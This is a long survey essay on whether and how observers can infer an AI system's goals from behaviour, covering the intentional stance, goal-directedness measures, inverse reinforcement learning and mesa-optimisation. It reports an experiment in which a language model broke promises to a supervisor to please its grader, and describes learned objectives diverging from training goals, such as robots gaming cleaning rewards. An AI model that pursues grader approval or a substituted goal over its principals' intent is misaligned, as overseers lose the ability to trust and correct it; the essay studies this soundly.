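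This reply deals well with the twitching robot. A utility function that rewards each random twitch takes as long to write down as the list of twitches, whereas "win at chess" takes three words. An observer who considers only goals with short descriptions will therefore never attribute this utility function to the robot.

Shimi's point narrows the search for a system's goal but does not make the goal easy to guess, because there are still a great many short goals. There are over a million strings of twenty binary digits, and each extra digit doubles the number. The observer also needs evidence to choose between short goals. In Ngo's example of the system that solves mathematics problems, "solve them by any means" and "solve them by thinking" are both short, and they lead to the same behaviour throughout training. A goal's length also depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. "Get cheese"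 is a short goal for an animal with a concept of cheese, but a long one if it has to be described as patterns of light on the retina. Ngo thinks a system's goals are made up of whatever concepts it has, so an observer would need to know those concepts to tell which goals are simple for that system.

Shimi also noticed a tension in Ngo's position. Ngo had tentatively suggested that the goals of advanced AI systems would resemble high-level human thought more than low-level thought. If so, people would have some prior knowledge of those goals after all. Ngo had already admitted to being "pretty confused" about the question.

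### Systems that pursue a goal badly

Ngo also objects that the intentional stance makes no allowance for bounded rationality, where a system tries to achieve a goal but doesn't always take the best actions. For example, a beginner at chess wants to win but often makes terrible moves, so an opponent who always expects the best move will often be wrong.

Dennett tells us to start by assuming perfect rationality and then revise downwards. When someone surprises us, we usually look first for something they didn't know or didn't care about, and only then question their rationality. But this leaves the observer with many ways to explain the same behaviour. Suppose a chess program leaves its rook undefended. It may have missed the threat, it may be setting a trap, or its makers may have programmed it to let children win. Each explanation fits the move, but they lead to different predictions about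 the rest of the game.

Dennett accepts that intentional predictions become increasingly "cumbersome and undecidable" as we discover more imperfections in a system, and that eventually we stop assuming it is rational and return to the design stance.

Dennett would also accept much of Ngo's complaint that the stance does not reduce agency to anything simpler. In 1971 he called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it presupposes rationality without explaining it. A theorist who describes part of a brain as sending a message assumes that another part can understand it. Dennett compares this to taking out a loan, which the theorist must repay by finding a mechanism that does the job without understanding. He adds that a successful intentional prediction does not confirm any particular account of how the system works. An observer could therefore repeatedly predict an AI system's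 behaviour correctly without knowing what produces it.

Shimi had a different complaint, that the stance gives no way to compute how goal-directed a system is. Researchers have developed formal versions that provide one and also make some allowance for mistakes.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a statistical comparison. They describe a "device" by a rule that takes its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it optimises. An observer watches what a system does and asks how probable that behaviour would be under each kind of description. If the observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

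P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "start heating if it is too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a clearer case, an animal that seeks food in many different ways in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical mechanism covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, but the goal is common to all of it. Orseau and colleagues use the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well just by reacting to the board, without searching through future moves. But a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants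 to win" is very short.

They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move based only on the square in front and the previous move, which still allows hundreds of trillions of different rules. Each agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, but it sometimes takes a wrong step. The table gives the odds that follow from their results.

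| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | 270 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle's slow journey to the blue balloon partly addresses Ngo's worry about bounded rationality. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but the balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would have been very unlikely to get it there.

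In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another instead. The program classified it as an agent when Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that switch goals, but would have classified it as a device if they had considered only agents with one fixed goal. The result therefore depended on which kinds of agent they had thought of beforehand. They had also limited the program to four possible goals. In principle, an observer could consider every goal that a computer program can express and give more weight to those with shorter programs, which would make Shimi's suggestion precise, but no computer could carry out the full calculation.

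Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a project mentored by Ngo, propose a measure that doesn't require a list of possible goals. They estimate how much more likely a policy is to result from optimising for a randomly chosen goal than from choosing a policy at random. They generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states each. For half of them they computed the best policy for randomly placed rewards, and for the other half they used a random policy. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The most useful feature was whether a policy ever stayed in one state, which the optimised policies tended to avoid. A method like this might show that a system is pursuing a goal nobody has guessed, but it doesn't identify the goal.

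### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It requires a model of how a system with a given utility function U would behave, including a system that isn't very good at getting what it wants. For each average level of utility that a system could achieve, they therefore take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. The score of a policy π is then:

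MEG(π, U) = max over m of the average, under π, of Σ [log m(a | s) − log(1/k)]

Here *m* is one of these model policies, m(a | s) is the probability it gives to the action *a* that the system takes in situation *s*, and *k* is the number of actions available. The sum covers all of the system's decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and turns towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model that predicts the mouse best also turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average score, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice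 between two options. A mouse that always turned away would also have an MEG of 0.69, because the measure depends only on how far the mouse's results differ from chance, in either direction. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead.

The measure handles random slips well, but not consistent mistakes. Suppose a mouse wants the cheese but wrongly believes the cheese is always on the left. It always turns left, so it finds the cheese half the time. No model in the set predicts the mouse's turns better than a coin toss, so its MEG for cheese is zero. Someone using Dennett's original procedure could attribute the false belief as well as the desire, and would then predict every turn. Part of Ngo's objection therefore still applies to the formal version.

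When we don't know a system's utility function, we can search for the one that gives the highest score, which may not be the goal the system was trained on. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal area on a grid without being blown over a cliff. They enlarged the goal area in stages, until it ran for four squares along two edges of the grid. As the task became easier, the best policy's score for the true reward fell, since succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

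It can also be hard to tell a final goal from an instrumental one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a target only through an intermediate state, the system will score at least as high on their measure for the intermediate state as for the target. Suppose a man saves money only to buy a house, and his actions affect whether he gets the house only through how much he saves. On this measure, he will seem at least as intent on having money as on having the house.

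The observer also has to decide which features of the world the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out. But the score may be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out a feature that the system's goal depends on. They therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there isn't one.

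### Is the goal in the system or in the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. The score depends on which model someone chooses. In one of their examples, two mice are competing for the same cheese, and one moves away from it. It may be bad at following a scent, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. To find out, we would have to consider what each mouse expects the other to do, and what it thinks the other expects of it. This calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. They say MEG avoids the problem by assuming just one agent in an otherwise random environment.

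They also think that Dennett's own view rules out objective measurement, because it gives him no grounds for calling one attribution of beliefs and goals the true one if several predict a system's behaviour successfully.

A defender of Dennett could reply that fitting a model well is all he ever meant by having a goal, and that whether a model fits is an objective matter. Lecture slides by Boda (2022), in *Sociophysics*, quote Dennett's test of whether a pattern is real: "can you make money betting on it?" The mouse passes this test, because a gambler who can see the cheese can profit by betting at even odds that the mouse will turn towards it. If she stakes 60% of her money each time, her money will grow in the long run by about 21% per bet, whatever her views on the philosophy of mind. The natural logarithm of that growth factor, 1.21, is 0.19, which is the mouse's MEG. In *Real Patterns*,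 Dennett defends a comparison between beliefs and centres of gravity, which can't be found by cutting an object open but are very useful for working out when it will tip over.

Rajcic and Søgaard also objected that the mouse's route does not show whether it wants cheese or is just hungry. The computer scientist John McCarthy answered objections of this kind in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He wrote that concepts like belief make sense only within approximate theories, and that it is unfair to reject them because they have no precise meaning in every conceivable situation. When the difference matters, we can often test for it. For example, if the mouse eats bread just as eagerly, hunger was the better explanation. If no test could ever distinguish two explanations, Dennett would say that there is nothing further to find out.

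This seems a good answer for mice, and Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept it, agreeing that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings. But the gambler's winnings depend on the mouse staying in the same kind of grid. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which they observe a system, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different surroundings. They suggest that understanding a network's internal algorithms might let researchers identify its goals in a way that still holds when conditions change.

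Telling apart two possible goals of an AI system may require a test that nobody wants to run, such as giving the system a real chance to take over other people's computers. Rajcic and Søgaard would use simulations instead, though they recognise that these are informative only if they are realistic enough. Even unlimited observation can settle only so much because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs.

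## How much can be inferred from behaviour alone

A woman who always drives to work over the bridge may like the view, or she may want to get there quickly. Even if we know she wants to get there quickly, she may believe that the bridge is the shorter route or that the tunnel is usually jammed. These explanations all fit her behaviour so far, but they lead to different predictions. If the city adds a lane to the tunnel, she may switch if she was avoiding the jams, but not if she likes the view. An observer therefore can't always tell from an agent's behaviour what it wants or what it believes. Researchers have proved results about inferring both goals and beliefs.

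### Many goals for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a lot of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with the policy and searches for a reward function under which that policy would be a good one. A reward function is a rule that assigns a reward to each action in each situation. The observer usually assumes that the agent always chooses the best action, or does so apart from random slips.

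*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work alongside very similar mathematics that economists developed independently. One of its examples is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that past sales are a poor guide to what would happen under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues inferred what Danish buyers want from a car and used this to predict how they would respond to other taxes, which a model that only imitated past purchases could not do well.

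Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions fit the same policy. Some of the differences between them are harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, doesn't change what the agent should do. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any policy, but an observer can set it aside as uninformative.

Other differences matter. Let r(s, a) be the agent's real reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that this action leads to situation *s′*. Let β be a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Now give every situation an arbitrary number h(s) and define a new reward:

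r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

An agent with this reward gets a bonus for where it is heading and loses it when it moves on. On average the bonuses and deductions cancel, except for the deduction at the start, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy doesn't change. Both rewards therefore produce the same data, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no estimation method can tell them apart.

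Suppose the woman takes the bridge on 80% of mornings and the tunnel on the rest. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always fit such behaviour perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.22 for the bridge and −1.61 for the tunnel. Like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, this only restates the behaviour. If roadworks then block the far end of the bridge, a woman who wants to reach work quickly will switch to the tunnel. An agent with the logarithmic reward would still take the bridge on 80% of mornings, because its reward for crossing still includes the value of arriving early, which crossing no longer brings.

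Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions are consistent with various kinds of data. These functions all give the same best policy in the environment where the agent was observed, but they can disagree in a new one. For example, a man who keeps buying drinks from a machine that gives him tea or coffee with equal probability may value each at 1, or coffee at 2 and tea at 0, or coffee at 200 and tea at −198. He behaves the same way in every case because the average is 1. But if the machine runs out of coffee, the next drink is worth 1, 0 or −198 to him. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally for rewards that can depend on what an action leads to. If an action's effects have changed, then for any value we choose, some reward function assigns that value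 to the action and still fits the old behaviour.

### Choosing the agent's surroundings

An observer who can change the agent's surroundings can learn much more. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, offers a smaller reward and the agent passes through it only when it lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. If the agent goes to y instead when x is eleven steps away and y is only four, then y must be rewarding, and the observer can estimate by how much. If each step of delay makes a reward worth 20% less to the agent, y must be worth at least a fifth as much as x, because x is seven steps farther away and 0.8⁷ is about 0.21.

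Amin and Singh prove that an observer with complete control over the effects of actions can measure the whole reward function, apart from the choice of units. The observer first pairs up the situations and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other one in the pair. As in a knockout tournament, each round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding situation. A second tournament finds the least rewarding one. For each remaining situation, the observer offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, the same kind of comparison that defines von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. Each environment can test all the situations at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. For 1,000 situations, about thirty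 environments would be enough to measure every reward to within a thousandth of the range from worst to best.

Observing an agent in just two environments can be enough to infer its goals, if the environments differ sufficiently and the agent's choices are noisy in a known way. Rawat and Rust credit this result to Cao and colleagues. The noise helps because it shows how strong a preference is. An agent that picks tea over water 99% of the time probably cares more about the difference than one that picks tea 60% of the time, but without noise both would pick tea every time.

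These results depend on strong assumptions. Amin and Singh's agent behaves optimally in every environment, so it must understand each new one perfectly. Its reward never changes, and the observer knows what it would do in every situation, including those it never reaches. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic for an observer to be able to change an agent's surroundings arbitrarily, so they also tested an observer who could only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze, where one square gave a reward of 10 and five others gave 1. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had an error of more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, worked better. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) think the assumptions behind the full result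 are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

Researchers can still use the basic idea on such agents, and they can vary an agent's beliefs instead of its surroundings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model was trying to do what its developers intended or to please its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. These goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

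The model was a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. It broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. In both cases it mostly did what it had learned the grader rewards, whereas a model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

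### When the agent's rationality is unknown

Amin and Singh assume the observer knows that the agent chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know this. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. But every possible R fits when paired with some planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

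Behaviour that fits the true explanation also fits one in which both the goal and the way of choosing actions are reversed. A woman who wins at chess may want to win and choose good moves, or she may want to lose and choose the moves that serve that goal worst. Watching her play other games won't show which is true if she could be choosing just as perversely in all of them.

Shimi suggested that an observer could narrow down a system's goals by considering only goals with short descriptions, but this doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The mirror image only reverses the reward and the planner, so it takes hardly any longer to describe than the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some useless explanations, such as one in which the planner ignores its reward, are shorter than the sensible one. Their argument is partly informal, because the length of a description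 depends on the language. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be inferred from any amount of behaviour.

This is a bigger problem for helping an agent than for predicting it. Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in machines that learn what people want and act on it. Such a machine would make a serious mistake if it helped the chess player lose when she wanted to win. But both explanations predict the same moves in every game, so a forecaster could use either. A forecaster has difficulty when explanations predict the same behaviour in the situations seen so far but different behaviour in new ones.

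### Many beliefs for the same behaviour

Knowing an agent's goal makes it easier to infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server wants to win the game, and made some assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs. They could then infer from the direction of the serves how much the players thought each choice affected their chances of winning.

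Bellot and colleagues ask how well an observer who knows a system's goal can predict its decisions in a new situation. They assume that the system has a world model, meaning information it can use to predict the effects of its actions, and that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to this model. They represent the model as a set of equations describing what causes what. The observer has unlimited data on what follows each decision, including how much utility the system gets, but can't see the model.

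A system is called *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for everything the observer can measure there, whichever decision the system makes. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision *d*, where V is the set of measured variables, P_d gives the real probabilities and P̂_d gives the model's. It may be reasonable to assume this of a system trained in the environment by reinforcement learning. But a grounded system can still be wrong about why things happen, and this affects what it expects when someone intervenes.

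In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is recorded as 0 or 1. The AI might have either of two world models, A and B. Both contain five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. The models match on each type's natural blood pressure and on which types normally recover on each treatment, so they fit the same data.

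Now suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows whether each type recovers on treatment 0 and on treatment 1, in that order.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Without the second drug, both models | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
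| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Expected utility | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the second drug, the system prefers treatment 1 whichever model it has. With the drug, it will choose treatment 1 if it has model A and treatment 0 if it has model B. The observer can't tell which model it has, and so can't predict its choice. Types 1 and 4 already had a blood pressure of 1, so the drug doesn't affect them and both models must make the same predictions for them. For the other 60% of patients, the data show only what happens at a blood pressure of 0, so the models' predictions can differ when the drug raises it to 1.

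### When prediction succeeds

Bellot and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. Suppose someone fixes a variable such as blood pressure at the value *z*, and the system knows nothing else about the patient. Let Y be its utility, which is 1 or 0. The system must expect a utility of at least P_d(z, Y = 1) from decision *d*, which is the probability that a patient naturally has the value *z* and recovers. This figure assumes the worst about everyone else. The most it can expect from another decision *d\** is P_d\*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d\*(z), which assumes the best about everyone else. The observer can rule out *d\** if the worst case for *d* is better than the best case for *d\**, which simplifies to:

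P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d\*(z, Y = 0) > 1

In the medical example, the left side is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 when we try to rule out treatment 0 and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 when we try to rule out treatment 1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The full theorem allows the system to know some context *c*, such as the patient's age. For decision *d*, let q_d be the probability that a patient naturally has both this context and the value *z*, let u_d be the average utility among such patients, and let m_d be the probability that a patient's natural value is something other than *z*. The condition becomes:

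q_d u_d / (q_d + m_d) > (q_d\* u_d\* + m_d\*) / (q_d\* + m_d\*)

The left side is still the worst case for *d*, and the right side is the best case for *d\**.

A system is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. The two are equivalent when there are only two possible decisions. With more, weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decisions ruled out are the dangerous ones. The theorem also shows that if no pair of decisions meets the condition, two world models always exist that fit all the data but imply different best decisions, so better analysis of the same data would not make the system predictable.

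Prediction requires the new situation to have been common in the data. In the simple version, *z* must have occurred naturally more than half the time, averaged over the two decisions, because otherwise the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Only 40% of the patients in the example had a blood pressure of 1, so no pattern of recoveries could have made the system predictable. Suppose instead that 90% had this blood pressure, and that 80% of patients on treatment 1 both had it and recovered, compared with 30% of those on treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 1 is then 0.8 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the system is certain to choose treatment 1.

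Data from other environments can narrow the possibilities further if the system is grounded in those environments too. But if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever data they have.

All of this assumes that the observer knows what the system is maximising. An observer who is unsure can infer less from its behaviour than the theorem suggests. Bellot and colleagues also consider a medical AI whose own idea of health differs from the recorded one. In the original example, the observer knows that the system's expected utility for treatment 1 is at most 0.4 below its expected utility for treatment 0. If the observer knows only that the system's idea of health covers at least 90% of recorded recoveries, this limit widens to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas are related, it widens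 to 1, the largest difference possible, and the data are no help.

The theorem also assumes that the system reliably maximises expected utility. A system trained never to take certain harmful actions, even when they would be useful, would need a different analysis.

In another respect, the theorem understates how well a forecaster can do. It concerns what an observer can prove, so its limits take in every model that fits the data, however implausible. Model B, for example, implies that raising the blood pressure of type 5 patients makes treatment 0 work on them, and a doctor might know enough about the treatment to dismiss this. Bellot and colleagues show that some causal knowledge can tighten the limits. A forecaster can therefore often do better than the theorem implies, but only by using information beyond the system's behaviour.

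### Looking inside the system

The system itself is one such source of evidence. An observer who could read the medical AI's world model could predict its choice just by checking what the model implies for a blood pressure of 1.

Arghal and colleagues attempted something similar by asking GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to find its way through small mazes. In mazes with a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it believed the key would be useful or was just drawn to keys. The researchers also trained classifiers on the numbers the model computes internally, and used them to recover a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. An observer with such a map can begin to distinguish a model that is mistaken about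 where its goal is from one that is heading for something else.

This is a much easier problem than the medical one. Arghal and colleagues knew the real maze and had told the model its goal, so they knew what to look for. An observer of the medical AI would need to find out what it predicts would happen in circumstances that have never arisen, and it may not have computed those predictions yet. Bellot and colleagues offer their equations only as a mathematical description of how a system decides, so there may be nothing inside the AI that resembles them. They also caution that if the observer asked the system what it would do, its answer might not match its behaviour.

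Even a complete reading of the system's world model would reveal only its predictions. To identify its goals, an observer would need to know what form a goal takes inside a system.

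## Defining an agent by internal search

One proposal is that a system's goal is the standard it uses to compare its options. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimiser* if it has three things:

- A search space, which is a set of options such as possible outputs, plans or strategies.
- A search, which is a process inside the system that looks through the options for good ones.
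- An explicitly represented objective, which is something inside the system that determines how high each option scores.

A program that plans a delivery round is an optimiser by this definition. It compares many orders in which the van could make its stops, and its objective is a formula for the total distance. A driver who takes his usual route may get round just as quickly, but he isn't searching. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser either, because the only search took place in its designer's mind.

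This is a cognitive definition, so it avoids the problem Shah found with utility functions. Hubinger and colleagues accept that we can describe a bottle cap as having the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but the cap doesn't use that objective to choose what it does. An optimiser computes its behaviour from its objective, so they expect it to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar situations. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having a consistent objective.

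### How a trained system could get a different objective

Training searches for settings of a network's weights that score high on the design objective. If the resulting network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Such a network has its own objective, which nobody wrote down.

The two objectives can differ because training usually judges a network only by its behaviour. If we assume that the network always finds the best policy for its own objective, then:

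θ\* = arg max over θ of E[O_design(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_own(π | θ)]

θ stands for the network's weights and θ\* for the weights that training selects. O_design is the design objective, O_own is the objective that the weights encode, π_θ is the policy the network chooses, and E is an average. O_own affects the result only through the policy it leads to, so training can select any O_own that leads to a high-scoring policy.

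Suppose a network learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It might acquire the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors and red boxes, a network with the second objective would skilfully find its way to a box.

This can happen even when the training data show what the reward is for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward arrives when the lamp comes on, so someone studying the data could tell that it is for the light and not the pressing. But a network whose goal is light and a network whose goal is pressing buttons will both press as often as they can. They earn the same reward, so training does not favor either one.

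Cleaning robots are further examples. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors will clean well until it finds that it can tip the dust back out and sweep again. One that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner may start on the soil in a potted plant. A third wants as little stuff as possible to exist and cleans only because it mistakenly believes that this destroys the dirt, so it would stop if its world model improved.

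Training may even favour a substitute objective, because working out what serves the design objective takes effort. A child who dislikes pain can decide to avoid stubbing a toe much more quickly than a child who cares only about spreading its genes. The second child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

### Applying the definition

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, clearly qualifies as an optimiser. It changes a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that improves the network's score. Its options are settings of the weights, and its objective is a formula that programmers wrote.

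A typical chess engine also qualifies, because it looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions. If programmers wrote the search, the engine is not a mesa-optimiser, because a mesa-optimiser must arise through training. Hubinger and colleagues thought a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like this search to play chess well, and researchers have since found signs of learned planning in some game-playing networks.

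Under this definition, a network that has only learned good reflexes is not an agent. The network that collected keys and ignored chests might have been following a simple rule, such as going to a key if one is in sight and otherwise following the wall. This involves no search, except in the trivial sense that the network's last step picks the highest-scoring of a few moves. But in a place full of keys, it would make the same mistake as a planner with the goal of collecting keys. A system can therefore pursue something other than what training rewarded without any internal search, and a forecaster who looked only for optimisers would miss this.

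The human brain is the hardest case for this definition. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a mesa-optimiser that evolution produced. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people have other objectives and sometimes decide not to have children. The definition fits well when someone lists ten houses in a spreadsheet, scores them and buys the best one. Most human choices are less orderly, because a person usually compares at most three or four options, which habit and experience have already picked out from the rest. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the parts of the brain that make predictions are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process sensation. It may be just as hard to isolate a part that holds the objective.

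If the brain doesn't count as an optimiser, the definition excludes the clearest example of a system that pursues goals, and a system can be dangerous without being an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

### What counts as explicit

Ngo objects to the phrase "explicitly represented" for much the same reason. The delivery program's objective is a line of code that anyone can read and edit, but a network has no such line. If a network's objective is explicit when researchers can easily extract it, the same network could come to count as an optimiser just because their tools improved. If anything in the weights that determines what the network chooses counts as an explicit objective, then the network with good reflexes has one too.

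In the discussion under *AGI safety from first principles*, Shimi suggested that Ngo's account has the same problem. Three of Ngo's six abilities, self-awareness, planning and consequentialism, seemed to him to describe an optimiser without saying so, because a system can't judge outcomes without some objective to judge them by. Ngo answered that his account relies more on a system representing how good its choices are than on it representing an objective. For example, someone can feel that one job offer is better than another without having a formula for good jobs. Ngo didn't know how much of an improvement this was. Shimi still preferred Hubinger and colleagues' wording in one respect, because it at least makes the difficulty obvious.

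Ngo's requirement is easier for a brain to meet but less useful to a forecaster. Someone who could read off how highly a system rates each of its current options would know what it is about to do, but not how it will rate an option it has never considered. A forecaster would hope to learn that from finding the system's objective.

Ngo also objects that the definition puts gradient descent in the same category as human planners. Gradient descent is a local optimiser. It compares the current weights with slightly different ones and takes a small step, without evaluating long sequences of actions or their effects on the world. For example, it cannot account for someone being about to unplug the computer.

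*Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection from control. A selection process can try many options and keep the best, as gradient descent does with weights. A control process has to steer the one situation it is in, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. The essay points out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not control. Human planners do both, since they compare plans and then use the chosen one to steer events. Worries about advanced AI mostly concern systems that steer events, and a system can search without steering anything outside itself.

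### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Even a system that plans and acts in the world may not keep its goal in one place. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) calls a system's goal-directedness *clean* if its workings divide neatly into a "goal slot" and an engine for pursuing whatever is in the slot. The engine includes a world model and an ability to work out means to an end. The delivery program is clean because someone could replace distance with fuel consumption and it would plan just as well for the new objective.

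Goal-directedness is *messy* if it comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each triggered by particular situations. In a messy system, it is hard to say which parts are final goals, which are instrumental goals, and which are beliefs or skills.

Carlsmith thinks humans fall somewhere between relying on explicit reasoning and relying on heuristics. People can reason their way through an unfamiliar task and often do a decent job on the first try. But someone may also have no desire for a cookie until she walks past the jar, then reach in without thinking. He expects training that requires speed in familiar conditions to favour heuristics, and training on a wide variety of tasks to favour explicit reasoning. For example, a bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though those rules would not work in another market.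 Carlsmith thinks AI systems around or somewhat above the human level will plausibly remain messy to some extent.

He illustrates the difference with two equally able men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages, while Fred simply loves the work. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's pity and disgust will distract him and make him handle the animals less roughly. Bob's compassion is part of both what he values and how he works, so nobody could give him Fred's goal without changing other things about him. Carlsmith concludes that a small adjustment to the weights of a messy network may not be enough to redirect all its abilities towards a new goal.

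The same mixture makes a goal harder to find. In a clean system, researchers could look for the slot, read its contents and work out what the engine would do with them. But a representation of cookies they found in a messy system might affect behaviour only near the jar. To predict what the system would do somewhere new, they would have to know which heuristics would apply there and how these would interact. "She wants to lose weight" might still summarise most of what she does, in the way Dennett had in mind, even if no part of her brain corresponded to that goal.

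Carlsmith notes that messy systems are not necessarily safer, since humans are messy and still seek power. But he considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways current thinking about AI alignment could be badly mistaken, especially with networks whose workings nobody understands.

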